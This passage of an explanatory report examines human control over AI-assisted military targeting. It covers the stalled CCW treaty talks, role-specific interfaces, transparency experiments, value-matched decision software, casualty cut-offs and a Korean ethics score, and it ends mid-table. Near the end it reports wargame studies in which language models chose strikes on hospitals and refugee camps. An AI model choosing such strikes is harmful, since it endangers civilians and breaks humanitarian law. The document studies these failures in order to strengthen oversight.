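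The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block the mandate, JURIST reported. The expert group instead received two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted.

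The choice of the verb "elaborate" over "negotiate" was deliberate. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

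The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the result. In August, the ICRC had asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

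The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, gives some idea of what an agreement might require. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, have a human assess the legal obligations, and limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapons should not be able to change their missions significantly without human intervention.

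Delegates later changed the central phrase to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because it made clear that humans exercise the control. In September, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

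The December draft places most duties on states and assigns almost none to particular roles. It says that individuals remain responsible for their decisions and that states must ensure individual accountability, but it does not say who should verify a target or estimate the harm. It says that states should train and guide operators and people in the chain of command, but it does not mention analysts. The "human" who assesses the legal obligations could be a commander, a lawyer or someone else.

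The chair came closer to naming roles in September, when he explained which weapons the text covers. He referred to "personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack", which roughly describes the operations analyst, commander and operator. If those people have determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, a weapon that attacks that group can fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. If they have specified only a category and the weapon selects targets within it, the definition still applies. The phrase therefore helps to classify the weapon but gives none of them a duty.

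A treaty probably shouldn't name staff posts, because armed forces divide the work differently. But it could require each state to specify who is responsible for the evidence, the options and the approval. Under the December draft, a state could arguably satisfy the accountability rule by making the commander answerable for everything, even if an analyst had hidden the safer option. According to the ICRC, the July draft of the group's final report also required the weapon's operation to be traceable and explainable. If an autonomous weapon had hit the clinic, this requirement would at least help an investigator find out what the weapon had misidentified as a launcher.

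## Should each role have its own interface?

To judge what an analyst or a commander should have known, an investigator has to find out what was on that person's screen. In the case of the mislabelled clinic, the commander's share of the blame depended partly on whether the display showed the map's date or only a total of 0.18.

A role-specific interface gives each job in the workflow its own display and permissions. With a shared interface, everyone works from the same screen. Maven falls somewhere between the two, since it is one system whose permissions a force can restrict by role. The choice is easier to think about as four separate choices, because an interface can differ by role in four ways:

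- *What it shows*, such as a total score, the estimates behind it or a live video.
- *How it explains that*, for example by listing sources or by describing a trade-off.
- *What the person may edit*, such as an estimate, an option or a weight.
- *What the person may approve*, from a piece of evidence to the attack itself.

Four people could all see the commander's weights, for example, even if only the commander can change them.

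For the launcher beside the clinic, every role would start from the first officer's scores of 0.43 for striking now and 0.30 for waiting, where lower is better. The table lists suggestions for what each role would see of those scores and could do with them, based on the division of tasks proposed earlier.

| Role | Sees | Gets an explanation of | May edit | May approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | The 0.6 for civilian harm, with every source and its date | How each report changed the estimate | Evidence and estimates | The evidence as ready to use |
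| Operations analyst | Scores for all options, including rejected ones | Which input would change the ranking | Options and their planning details | The list of options as complete |
| Commander | Both totals, their parts and the weights | What each option trades between patients and troops | Weights, within headquarters' range | The attack |
| Operator | The limits, the facts behind them and the live picture | Which changes would make the attack wrong | Nothing in the score, but can report a change | Activation within the limits, or a stop |

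The explanations differ most between roles. The intelligence analyst needs to know that the 0.6 is based on three reports and that the newest is from Tuesday. The commander needs to know what 0.6 means in likely deaths and injuries. The operator needs the limit of two people outside the clinic instead of the 0.6. The legal adviser should be able to read all four views and enter an objection that nobody else can delete.

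### Separate screens or a common one?

The simplest argument for separate interfaces is that people have limited attention. An operator watching for an ambulance does not need the history of an intercepted radio message, and every extra panel is another place to look. The level of detail should also suit the job. An intelligence analyst needs to see more than a total in order to check it, but a commander given forty source reports may miss the one that matters.

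Separate interfaces can also keep people from taking over one another's decisions. For example, a commander whose troops are under rocket fire should not be able to lower the estimate of civilian harm. Separate permissions can prevent this without hiding the estimate from anyone. Much of the case for role-specific interfaces is about who can edit and approve, whereas most of the case against them is about what people can see.

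A common screen may help people understand one another's work. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) describes an experiment in which 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a combat simulator. Pairs who understood the task and the team in similar ways tended to work together better and perform better. This is only a correlation, and people can also reach a similar understanding by training together or talking.

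Disagreement is easier to see on a shared screen. Suppose one analyst puts civilian harm at 0.6 and another puts it at 0.3. With separate displays, each analyst might see their own figure while the commander sees an average of 0.45, which neither analyst believes.

People also have to cover for one another. If the intelligence analyst is asleep or wounded, someone else has to be able to read that analyst's screen. Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) cite a study of command teams in which specialised teams did better when the work was predictable, while teams whose members each covered several functions coped better with uncertainty. Targeting includes both kinds of work. Matching a weapon to a launcher is fairly predictable, but patients may arrive unexpectedly during the attack.

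### Pairs defending an air base

The experiments closest to this question are more than 25 years old. Cheryl Bolstad and Mica Endsley ran them for the US Air Force Research Laboratory with pairs of paid participants. One person played an air commander, whose radar showed unidentified aircraft approaching a base. The other played an intelligence officer, who saw three sensors' readings for each aircraft and told the commander what it was. The commander then decided which aircraft to shoot down. Pairs received reward points for destroying enemy aircraft and penalty points for letting them through.

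Bolstad and Endsley (1998), in *Information Dissonance, Shared Mental Models and Shared Displays*, tested 16 pairs of people. Partners sat side by side and shared displays by removing the barrier between their monitors. Each pair played five ten-minute rounds with the barrier and five without it. In half the pairs, the partners had read each other's job descriptions and planned together.

Reading both descriptions reduced penalties from about 218 points a round to 150. Pairs who started behind the barrier did worst in the first rounds, with 244 penalty points, against 173 or fewer in the other conditions. Intelligence officers were slower when they could see the commander's screen, but those who had seen it first and then lost it were the fastest of all. Bolstad and Endsley think these officers had learned their partner's job by watching. If so, a targeting staff might do best to train on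 one another's screens and then work mainly from their own.

A year later, Bolstad and Endsley (1999), in *The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness*, compared three arrangements, with six pairs in each:

- *No sharing.* A barrier separated the two people, who could still talk.
- *Full sharing.* Each could see the other's whole screen.
- *Abstracted sharing.* Each had a small panel with only what they needed from the other's screen. The commander's panel gave the sensor readings for aircraft that the officer had identified. The officer's panel listed the aircraft by distance from the base and gave the current reliability of each sensor.

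Each pair played nine six-minute rounds, with at most three, six or nine aircraft on the screen at once. With three aircraft, the arrangement made no significant difference. With six or nine, pairs with the small panels had the fewest penalty points. Across all rounds, pairs who could see everything earned the fewest rewards and the most penalties.

The small panels were not clearly better than no sharing. The two groups earned similar rewards, and the overall difference in penalties was not statistically significant. Commanders with the panels also took longest to attack, probably because they had more to consider. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against showing everyone everything than for showing them a summary.

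It also shows that pairs with full sharing coordinated more closely than the others but scored worst. More than half of the aircraft their officers identified were ones the commander had asked about, compared with less than a fifth in the other groups. A force that chose an interface based on how well its staff seemed to cooperate might have picked the wrong one.

The results are less certain than the published statistics suggest. Bolstad and Endsley analysed 162 rounds as if they were independent, although only 18 pairs played them. To share displays fully, participants had to look across at a neighbour's monitor, which is a poor version of a common screen. Bolstad and Endsley wrote in 1999 that teams in the earlier study had performed worse with a shared display, but the 1998 figures show that identification was slower and penalties did not increase. Every aircraft was also correctly labelled,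 and participants never had to judge how much harm to patients would be acceptable to destroy a launcher.

### How much of the machine's reasoning should people see?

Other experiments have studied people working alone and varied how much of the software's reasoning they see, which researchers call transparency. Many use three levels from a US Army Research Laboratory model: the software's goal, why it recommends an option, and what it predicts will happen if the person accepts.

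In an early test, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) varied the software's transparency while participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle (*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*). *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which covers two studies of this kind, reports that more transparency could improve operators' performance and help them trust the software about as much as it deserved. Adding information about uncertainty did not raise their trust further.

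*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated an interface and found that operators performed better when it showed uncertainty, even though it seemed less usable. A force that chose displays by asking its staff which they preferred might therefore remove information that helps them perform better.

More recent work comes largely from the University of Western Australia, where students choose between two unmanned vehicles for a mission. They compare travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot each vehicle, and a program recommends one. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment, the program was right 75 per cent of the time. Seeing its reasoning helped participants use its advice correctly, but seeing its confidence level did not.

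In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let participants choose how much of a program's reasoning to see. They ran two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, using a program that was right 80 per cent of the time. The fuller display showed how the program had scored each vehicle, so a careful participant could spot a factor it had missed.

Participants chose the fuller display for only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, even though it did not make them wait longer. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 participants never chose it. Participants used it more for missions they rated as difficult, but hardly more when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40 per cent of high-risk missions, against 37 per cent of low-risk ones). Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate.

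This suggests that people may miss important information when an interface puts it behind a button. Only money was at risk, and officers may behave differently when lives are at stake. But someone might still not press the button if the file on a building with patients inside looks routine.

Tatasciore and colleagues also combined the results of six of their group's experiments. On average, the fuller display made people better at accepting correct advice but not at rejecting wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the program in general. An explanation can therefore improve average accuracy without helping people catch the mistakes that matter most here. If an ethical decision model wrongly recommends striking, a clear explanation might even make the commander more likely to agree.

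*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for different displays. In the study, 142 students did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, one saw a medium amount and one saw a high amount, and some of this information was wrong. Participants decided faster and more accurately with recommendations, but they were worse at telling whether the information on the screen was correct.

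That suggests different displays for checking evidence and for choosing an option. The intelligence analyst has to notice that the map is out of date, so it would be better to withhold the model's recommendation until the analyst has finished the estimate. The commander has to choose, and may do so better with a recommendation, since extra information alone did not significantly improve the students' choices. This is an inference, because the students did both jobs themselves and never passed a checked estimate to someone else.

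### Who decides what the screen leaves out?

An operator can control a distant autonomous weapon only through an interface. In *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) agrees that an interface lets people monitor a weapon and take back control of it. But she stresses that how well this works depends on the setting, the design, the training and the difficulty of making decisions when circumstances change quickly. Software that learns creates further problems. For example, an operator may misread a warning if the weapon has started to issue it in different situations since the operator learned what it meant.

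The operator needs more than a stop button. *Autonomy artificial intelligence and robotics*, from the ICRC, says that a supervisor must also understand the situation and have enough time to intervene. The operator's view should therefore show how much longer a stop command would work. It should also show whether the radio link is up, because a stop button that still looks active after the link has failed is worse than no button.

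In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) looked at a more complete interface for Australia's Department of Defence. They imagined a future version of Allied IMPACT, a research system from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, the existing system let one operator manage 17 uninhabited vehicles, which would usually take about 68 people, or roughly four per vehicle.

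The future system might monitor the operator's voice and eye movements and show less information when the operator is under strain. Gaetjens and colleagues see a benefit in this, since interrupting a difficult task can cause mistakes. But the software might hide information that later proves vital. They ask who decides which information takes priority, whether each operator should be able to customise the display, and whether it is fair to blame someone for a decision made with less information.

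For targeting, one option would be to let operators change the layout but not the warnings. The commander could approve in advance which messages the software may delay, and the log should record each delayed message and how long it was held. Without that log, an investigator might assume that the operator had seen a report of an ambulance when the software was still holding it until the operator was less busy.

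Interfaces can also narrow people's choices. Operators of Allied IMPACT gave orders by selecting a "play", a ready-made task such as searching an area or inspecting a point. If no play suits the situation, an operator may see a better option but have no way to order it. Gaetjens and colleagues suggest tools for designing new plays on the spot, and training that helps operators feel able to depart from the software's suggestions.

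Allied IMPACT also has a tool that takes the operator through nine required steps, based on the law of armed conflict, before a weapon can fire. Another tool checks plans against operating policies. Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether the operator would know that the software had settled a conflict between two policies, and who should be able to overrule the software. They also think a slower or less accurate algorithm may sometimes be better if it is closer to the way people ought to make the decision.

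The study does not test any answers to these questions. It took the equivalent of about eight weeks' full-time work by one person, and the team did not have time to try out the seven risk scenarios they wrote.

### Software tuned to one commander

An interface could also adapt the recommendation itself to the person reading it. DARPA has studied this since 2022 in its In the Moment programme, which deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer. So far the programme has concentrated on military triage, in which medics choose whom to treat first. According to DARPA (2022), one group measures the attributes that guide a person's decisions, and another develops a score for how closely an algorithm matches that person. A third group runs the evaluation, and a fourth gives legal, moral and policy advice.

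*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) shows one way to measure an attribute such as risk aversion. Its scenarios describe casualties and offer several choices, some showing a high level of the attribute and others a low level. The software must pick the choice that fits the level it has been given.

In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the contractor Kitware describes its own version. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute. The system then uses ordinary arithmetic to select the option closest to the target person's profile.

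In an invented example using the launcher, the attribute is protecting one's own troops, and the language model rates striking now at 0.9 and waiting at 0.4. If the first officer's past choices average 0.5, waiting is the closer match, at a distance of 0.1 compared with 0.4 for striking. If the second officer's average 0.8, striking is closer by the same margin. Each officer is therefore recommended the option they would probably have chosen anyway.

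Choosing the closest option can also mean rejecting a better one. Suppose the smaller weapon protects the troops at 0.8 and is as safe for the patients as waiting. The first officer would surely welcome the extra protection, but 0.8 is further from 0.5 than 0.4 is, so the software would still recommend waiting. The method matches how strongly someone has favoured a value in the past rather than pursuing that value. The difference may rarely show in a triage dilemma where every choice sacrifices something.

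McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report how 64 US military medical staff responded to such software. They first measured four attributes in each person:

- whether they put patients who were to blame for the incident lower in the queue
- whether they favoured patients from their own unit
- how much they protected their own safety
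- whether they kept treating a patient or went to search for others

The participants then rated their trust in decision-makers that matched them to different degrees. They trusted closer matches more, but the correlation was only 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several, so matching accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a matched decision-maker and an unadjusted one, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time. Both results can be true because people can consistently choose the option they prefer even when they prefer it only slightly.

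According to Kitware, the goal for the programme's second phase is 85 per cent, up from 60. That phase began in April 2025, adds cyber security, and aims for delegation with no human in the loop. In related British trials, participants did not know at first that an AI had made the decisions, according to Pathfinder International. That is a good way to isolate the effect of shared values, but someone who would trust an unnamed medic because they share values might not trust software for the same reason.

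Trust is also the wrong measure if the person's values are the problem. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine which wounded soldiers are treated first. Software that copied a medic's preference for their own unit could therefore break the law, so a good match with the user's values is not enough. McVay and colleagues measured that preference for research, which does not mean that anyone plans to deploy it.

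A tuned model could still correct some of a commander's mistakes. If the commander has been awake for thirty hours and is about to order a strike that their earlier choices would have ruled out, the model will advise against it, and that advice may be right. The model could also flag a patrol report that the commander had missed. But it can't correct the commander's usual priorities, such as always undervaluing patients, because its designers built it to reproduce them.

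Such a tuned model would also agree with the commander more often, and Holbrook's experiments suggest that even random agreement makes people more confident. The commander might mistake this frequent agreement for independent support when it is closer to a repetition of their own opinion.

A model tuned to the commander could still be useful if the display also showed results under someone else's weights. The second officer would see 0.29 for striking and 0.43 for waiting under their own weights, beside 0.43 for striking and 0.30 for waiting under a reference set from headquarters. This would show that the recommendation depended on how much weight the officer gave the troops. The record should also state whose profile the model used, because a deputy who takes over may not know that the recommendations still reflect someone else's priorities.

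### One record, four views

It is probably best to give each role its own view of a single shared record. Everyone's screen would draw on the same evidence, options, weights and score, and each person could open the others' views, but only the owner of an input could change it. Bolstad and Endsley's small panels are a simple version of this, since each person kept their own screen and saw a few items from the other's. Gegoff's results support one exception, which is hiding the recommendation from the intelligence analyst until the estimate is complete.

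A wrong label in the common record would appear in all four views, so at least one person still has to check a source outside that record.

Because people often don't open the fuller view, anything that could reverse the decision has to appear in the ordinary one. Three things in particular should never be hidden:

- *Uncertainty.* Suppose the analyst can say only that civilian harm is between 0.3 and 0.6. With the first officer's weights, striking scores between 0.28 and 0.43, against 0.30 for waiting. The commander should see that striking is better only if the harm is below 0.34, and the analyst should know that this is the figure to investigate. A single midpoint would hide this from both of them.
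- *Dissent.* If two analysts disagree, the display should give both estimates and the reason for each, without averaging them.
- *Changed inputs.* An approval should apply to one version of the facts. If a later report reverses the ranking or breaks a limit, the approval should lapse until the commander renews it. Smaller changes could go into a list, so that constant alerts don't teach people to ignore them.

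Bolstad and Endsley's 1998 experiment shows why hiding conflicting sensor readings is dangerous. For a third of the aircraft, one or more sensors contradicted the others, and for another third some readings were missing. When a reading was missing, the intelligence officers acted as if it would have matched the rest, and they took no longer to decide. When the most reliable sensor contradicted the other two, they identified fewer than 60 per cent of the aircraft correctly, because sometimes that sensor was right and sometimes the others were. An interface that hid the conflicting reading would have made those aircraft seem easier to identify than they were.

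Showing dissent does little if nobody has to respond to it. *When Disagreement Matters*, a paper on AI in national security, argues that dissent makes a difference only if it reaches a forum with the authority to act. In a targeting staff, an analyst's objection should therefore appear on the commander's main screen, where it can delay the recommendation. If the objection is about weights the commander set, it should also go to the legal adviser or to headquarters.

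No published study appears to have tested this combined design with an ethical decision model. Bolstad and Endsley tested teams, but on a task without moral choices. The Australian experiments and In the Moment tested individuals, although In the Moment does deal with values. The newest studies leave the same gap. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compares how 165 people make moral decisions after advice from an AI, an AI that gives its reasoning, or other people, but the groups differ in who advises them, not in what job they do. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), 56 people used different versions of an interface to answer questions about videos. They said whether they would delegate a similar task in future, which is not the same as delegating a real one.

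Researchers could test these interfaces without a weapon. Teams of four would work through cases like the launcher beside the clinic, with some teams sharing one screen, some using separate screens, and some using separate views of one record. The researchers would plant a stale map in one case, leave a safer weapon out of the options in another, and have an ambulance arrive after the attack is approved in a third. They could count how many of these problems each team caught before the launch, and how many lawful attacks it stopped for no good reason.

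## Should the model and its interface differ by region?

A targeting staff that moves from a desert to a river delta keeps the same jobs, but much of the data in its software no longer applies. Boats replace pick-up trucks, trees hide the roads, and people shop, pray and harvest at different times. The staff should change the settings that describe the place, but not the legal requirements or the weight given to a civilian's life.

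| Setting | Vary by region? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain and weather | Yes | Dust covers the emblem on a hospital roof |
| Language | Yes | One village has three spellings in Latin letters |
| Patterns of civilian life | Yes | A road that is empty at noon fills up on market day |
| List of protected sites | Yes | A shrine is missing from foreign maps |
| Sensor performance | Yes | Farm machinery causes more false alarms |
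| Rules of engagement | Yes, by order | Headquarters forbids strikes near a border |
| Legal minimum | No | The rule on proportionality applies in every district |
| Value of a civilian life | No | Ten expected deaths count the same in any country |

A commander can still give more weight to troops who are in greater danger, as the second officer did with the launcher beside the clinic. But the reason has to be the danger, not where the patients come from. Testers can check this by changing only the name of the region and the nationality of the civilians, which should leave the score unchanged.

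The interface needs fewer regional changes than the data. Officers move between regions, so the layout should stay the same, with warnings where they expect them. But the intelligence analyst needs local place names in their original script, the original wording of a translated intercept, and the date of each local record.

### What local data adds and what it gets wrong

In the earlier sensor example, a flagged vehicle had an 82 per cent chance of being a launcher, but that chance can vary a lot by region. Suppose the staff move to farmland full of irrigation rigs, where the false alarm rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Among 100 vehicles, half of them launchers as before, the sensor now flags 45 launchers and 20 other vehicles, so the chance falls to 69 per cent. If only one vehicle in ten there is a launcher, the chance falls to 20 per cent, yet software with the old settings would still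 display 82 per cent.

Local data can also build in prejudice. Suppose 5 per cent of vehicles in each of two villages carry weapons. Patrols distrust the people of one village, so they search 400 vehicles there and only 100 in the other. They find weapons 20 times in the first village and 5 times in the second. Software that learns from the number of finds will rate the first village four times as dangerous. That rating brings more patrols, which find more weapons.

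Dividing the finds by the searches solves this problem, but it doesn't fix bad labels. If analysts recorded young men from one community as fighters on weak evidence, the software will learn that mistake. Knowing the dialect may help staff translate an intercept, but the software should not treat dialect, religion or ethnicity as evidence that someone is a fighter.

Even accurate local data goes out of date, as it did before the US strike on the school in Minab. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, relayed a Bloomberg investigation's finding that the Pentagon had used outdated data, satellite images and Maven. This links Maven to the strike more directly than the earlier accounts did, although the old data might have caused the error without it. Σγούρδου (2026), in *CNN*, a HuffPost Greece article on CNN's findings, reported that US personnel had ignored warnings about old information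 in the target database. If so, showing the date on the screen would not have been enough. A target with an expired record should stay off the list until an analyst renews the record.

### The casualty cut-off

For more than a decade, US forces also had a setting called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which was the number of civilian deaths a commander could expect from a strike without having to seek higher approval. It was a policy threshold, not a legal limit.

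Defense Daily traces the idea to 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan. A Predator drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four people near him might have been civilians. Peter Gersten, who ran the Predator cell, was sure they were bodyguards. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set civilian casualty limits in advance. According to Gersten, a commander with a limit of six could then tell the lawyers to stand down if four people were near the target.

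The cut-off determines only who has to decide whether the deaths would be excessive. That judgment depends on the target as well as the number. Four deaths may be excessive if the target is a lookout, and fifteen may be lawful if it is a launcher about to fire on a crowded town.

Its value has varied widely. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* took the figure for Iraq in 2003 from documents released by WikiLeaks, and attributed the low figure for Afghanistan to Washington's fear of a backlash. The figure for Gaza comes from an unnamed Israeli operator in Yuval Abraham's reporting, which Dorsey (2025) quotes in *Proportionality under Pressure*.

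| Campaign | Reported cut-off | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, later in the war | 6 | BuzzFeed News |
| Afghanistan, 2008, urban strikes | 35 | *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* |
| Afghanistan, during the troop surge | As low as 1 | BuzzFeed News |
| Islamic State, most targets, for much of the Obama years | 0 | Defense Daily |
| Gaza, after October 2023 | 20 | Dorsey |

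The cut-off also varied within a campaign. Gersten said it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (Military Times, April 2016) reported a greater tolerance for civilian deaths. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. Austin told him every time to do as he saw best, so by Gersten's account the calls delayed strikes but never stopped one.

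The Pentagon dropped the cut-off in 2018, and a spokesman said it had been neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, disagreed and saw strong evidence that lower cut-offs meant less harm to civilians. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a cut-off of zero went far beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Better records might have settled the matter, but Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that the military did not compare the deaths it expected with those that occurred. The Pentagon called its estimates rigorous and said it was generally impractical to measure how well a single tool worked.

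Garlasco also said his colleagues in 2003 had relied on very old Iraqi census figures. More recent information can also be incomplete. In March 2017, a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the officer who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside. Even a very low cut-off would not have stopped the strike, because the staff expected it to harm few people or none.

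If programmers make the cut-off for senior approval a parameter in software, rounding and missing data can let through strikes that a senior officer should have reviewed. If the cut-off is zero and the program rounds its estimates to the nearest whole person, a strike with 0.4 expected deaths passes. A hundred such strikes would kill about 40 people without any senior officer having to approve them. If the population data misses half the residents, a cut-off of 5 will let through strikes that could kill 10. A program that searches thousands of combinations of weapon, time and aim point will make this worse, because the options that fall under the limit will tend to be those whose harm it has underestimated.

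Dorsey warns that commanders may anchor on the software's first casualty figure even when later information contradicts it. She also fears that they will rubber-stamp the calculation, although the law requires them to judge each attack on its own facts. The software could reasonably use a casualty cut-off to choose which officer to alert. But the cut-off should not determine whether the software marks a strike as acceptable, or how much a civilian death adds to an ethical score. Otherwise, a political decision about who approves strikes in Afghanistan or Iraq would change how much Afghan or Iraqi deaths count in that score.

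### A score built from four sets of national ethics

A Korean government-funded model tries to put national differences into the score itself. In Compliance's *A Combat Scenario-Based Model for Quantifying Ethical Decision‑Making in Military AI* (2025) reprints the paper, which its authors presented at a conference in Thailand in November 2025. The model is for AI fighter pilots, and it produces a score in four steps:

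1. It calculates a national ethics score from US, European, South Korean and Chinese criteria, each with its own weight.
2. It calculates a legal score from military necessity, proportionality, distinction, unnecessary suffering and honour.
3. It multiplies both scores by a tactical factor, which combines awareness of the situation, time pressure, survivability and compatibility with allies.
4. It combines the results, using a weight called δ (delta) to set the balance between national ethics and law.

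The American criteria are responsibility, fairness, traceability, reliability and governability. The European ones include human autonomy and the prevention of harm, and the Korean ones include human dignity and controllability. China has not published ethical principles for military AI, so the researchers assumed that its forces would follow national security, social stability and centralised control, which come from general Chinese guidance on AI.

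These criteria reflect the national standards the software follows, not the place where it operates, so the model would not help a Korean pilot who moves from mountains to open sea. Many of them also concern how to build and govern AI, so an air strike on a hospital could fully meet a criterion such as traceability.

A bigger problem is that the model lets other scores offset a low legal score. Suppose an attack scores 0.2 on law and 0.9 on national ethics, and δ gives them equal weight. The combined score is 0.55, even though the attack probably breaks the law. The weighted sum for the launcher had the same weakness. The tactical factor makes this worse, because time pressure can change an attack's legal score even if the expected harm and military advantage stay the same.

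#### Does a stable score mean a safe decision?

The researchers ran the model on 38 scenarios, from emergency air support to a hostage situation. They tried 100 combinations of parameter values, 1,000 sets of tactical conditions and seven values of δ. They then grouped the scenarios, partly by how much the scores varied.

| Group | Scenarios | Advice on human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 6 | It "can be minimized" |
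| Borderline | 17 | Allies should coordinate to prevent ethical conflicts |
| Unstable | 11 | People must intervene |
| Missing from the table | 4 | None |

The stable group includes a limited air strike in a populated area (S3) and the decision to shut down an AI weapon (S32), which is a strange decision to leave mostly to AI. The unstable group, where people must step in, includes deciding whether to protect civilian facilities (S34), but an air strike in a populated area will often raise that question.

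The advice rests on mistaking a stable score for a correct one. A program that gave every attack a score of 0.8 would be perfectly stable. If a map labels a clinic as a storehouse, all 1,000 sets of tactical conditions will repeat the error, and the score may hardly change. The simulation measures how sensitive the score is to the chosen numbers, and the researchers did not compare the scores with the judgement of pilots, lawyers or anyone else. It also covers a fairly narrow range of tactical conditions. Their values came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95 per cent lay between 0.3 and 0.7. A pilot with almost no idea of what is below would fall outside that range.

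The researchers also found that the combined score varied less than the separate ones in most scenarios, especially when δ was near 0.5, and took this as a sign of robustness. But averaging usually reduces variation. If two unrelated scores each have a standard deviation of 0.10, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.07, even if both scores are meaningless.

The four missing scenarios are a response to friendly fire (S29), a simultaneous attack and airspace conflict (S30), choosing targets in a coalition strike (S33) and recognising an enemy's gesture of surrender (S38). According to the text, the legal scores for S29 and S30 varied a great deal, and S38 scored low on national ethics. Leaving the four out makes the results look tidier. The omission of S38 is the most worrying because attacking someone who has clearly surrendered is a war crime.

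The table also contradicts the text about S31, escorting a civilian aircraft under threat. The table lists S31 as stable, which the researchers define as having consistent national and legal scores, but the text puts its legal score among the most variable. Two other differences may be easier to explain. The text describes S11, a pre-emptive strike on a command centre, as stable on law, and S22, choosing a route home after a mechanical failure, as stable on national ethics. The table puts both in the unstable group, which could be because each is unstable on the other score.

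A more modest use of the model is to test whether a recommendation depends on a disputed value. Staff can replace Chinese criteria with American ones and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, that is a reason to involve a person in the decision, though an unchanged recommendation doesn't justify leaving people out.

### Do language models treat regions differently?

The Korean researchers wrote down their national criteria, but a language model may have absorbed regional assumptions from its training data that nobody chose. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, looks for such assumptions by setting the same air crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, without using real country names.

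Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 30 simulations each, ten per region. In every simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country took three actions a turn from a list of 30, making 252 actions per simulation. Half the actions on the list were strikes, including five on purely civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
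|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Such strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The choice of model mattered much more than the region. Region had no significant effect on strikes against civilian targets. For dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, Gemini 2.5 chose 1.82 times as many strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe. LLaMA 3.1 chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. GPT-4o's regional differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

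Ten simulations per region are too few to rule out a smaller bias. Drinkall also warned that including so many strikes among the actions may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. The models were playing governments rather than a targeting staff. The average expected death toll from a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This result still matters for planning software that works over many turns, because a short test would have missed the increase.

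Newer models have since replaced all three. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine more recent ones in January and February 2026, and some of those are no longer current either. They used 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The compliance figure is the share of legal constraints that a model's recommendations respected. Tactical quality runs from 0 to 1 and covers the choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of one's own troops. Four of the nine models show the range:

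| Model | Legal compliance | Tactical quality, open or desert | Tactical quality, urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
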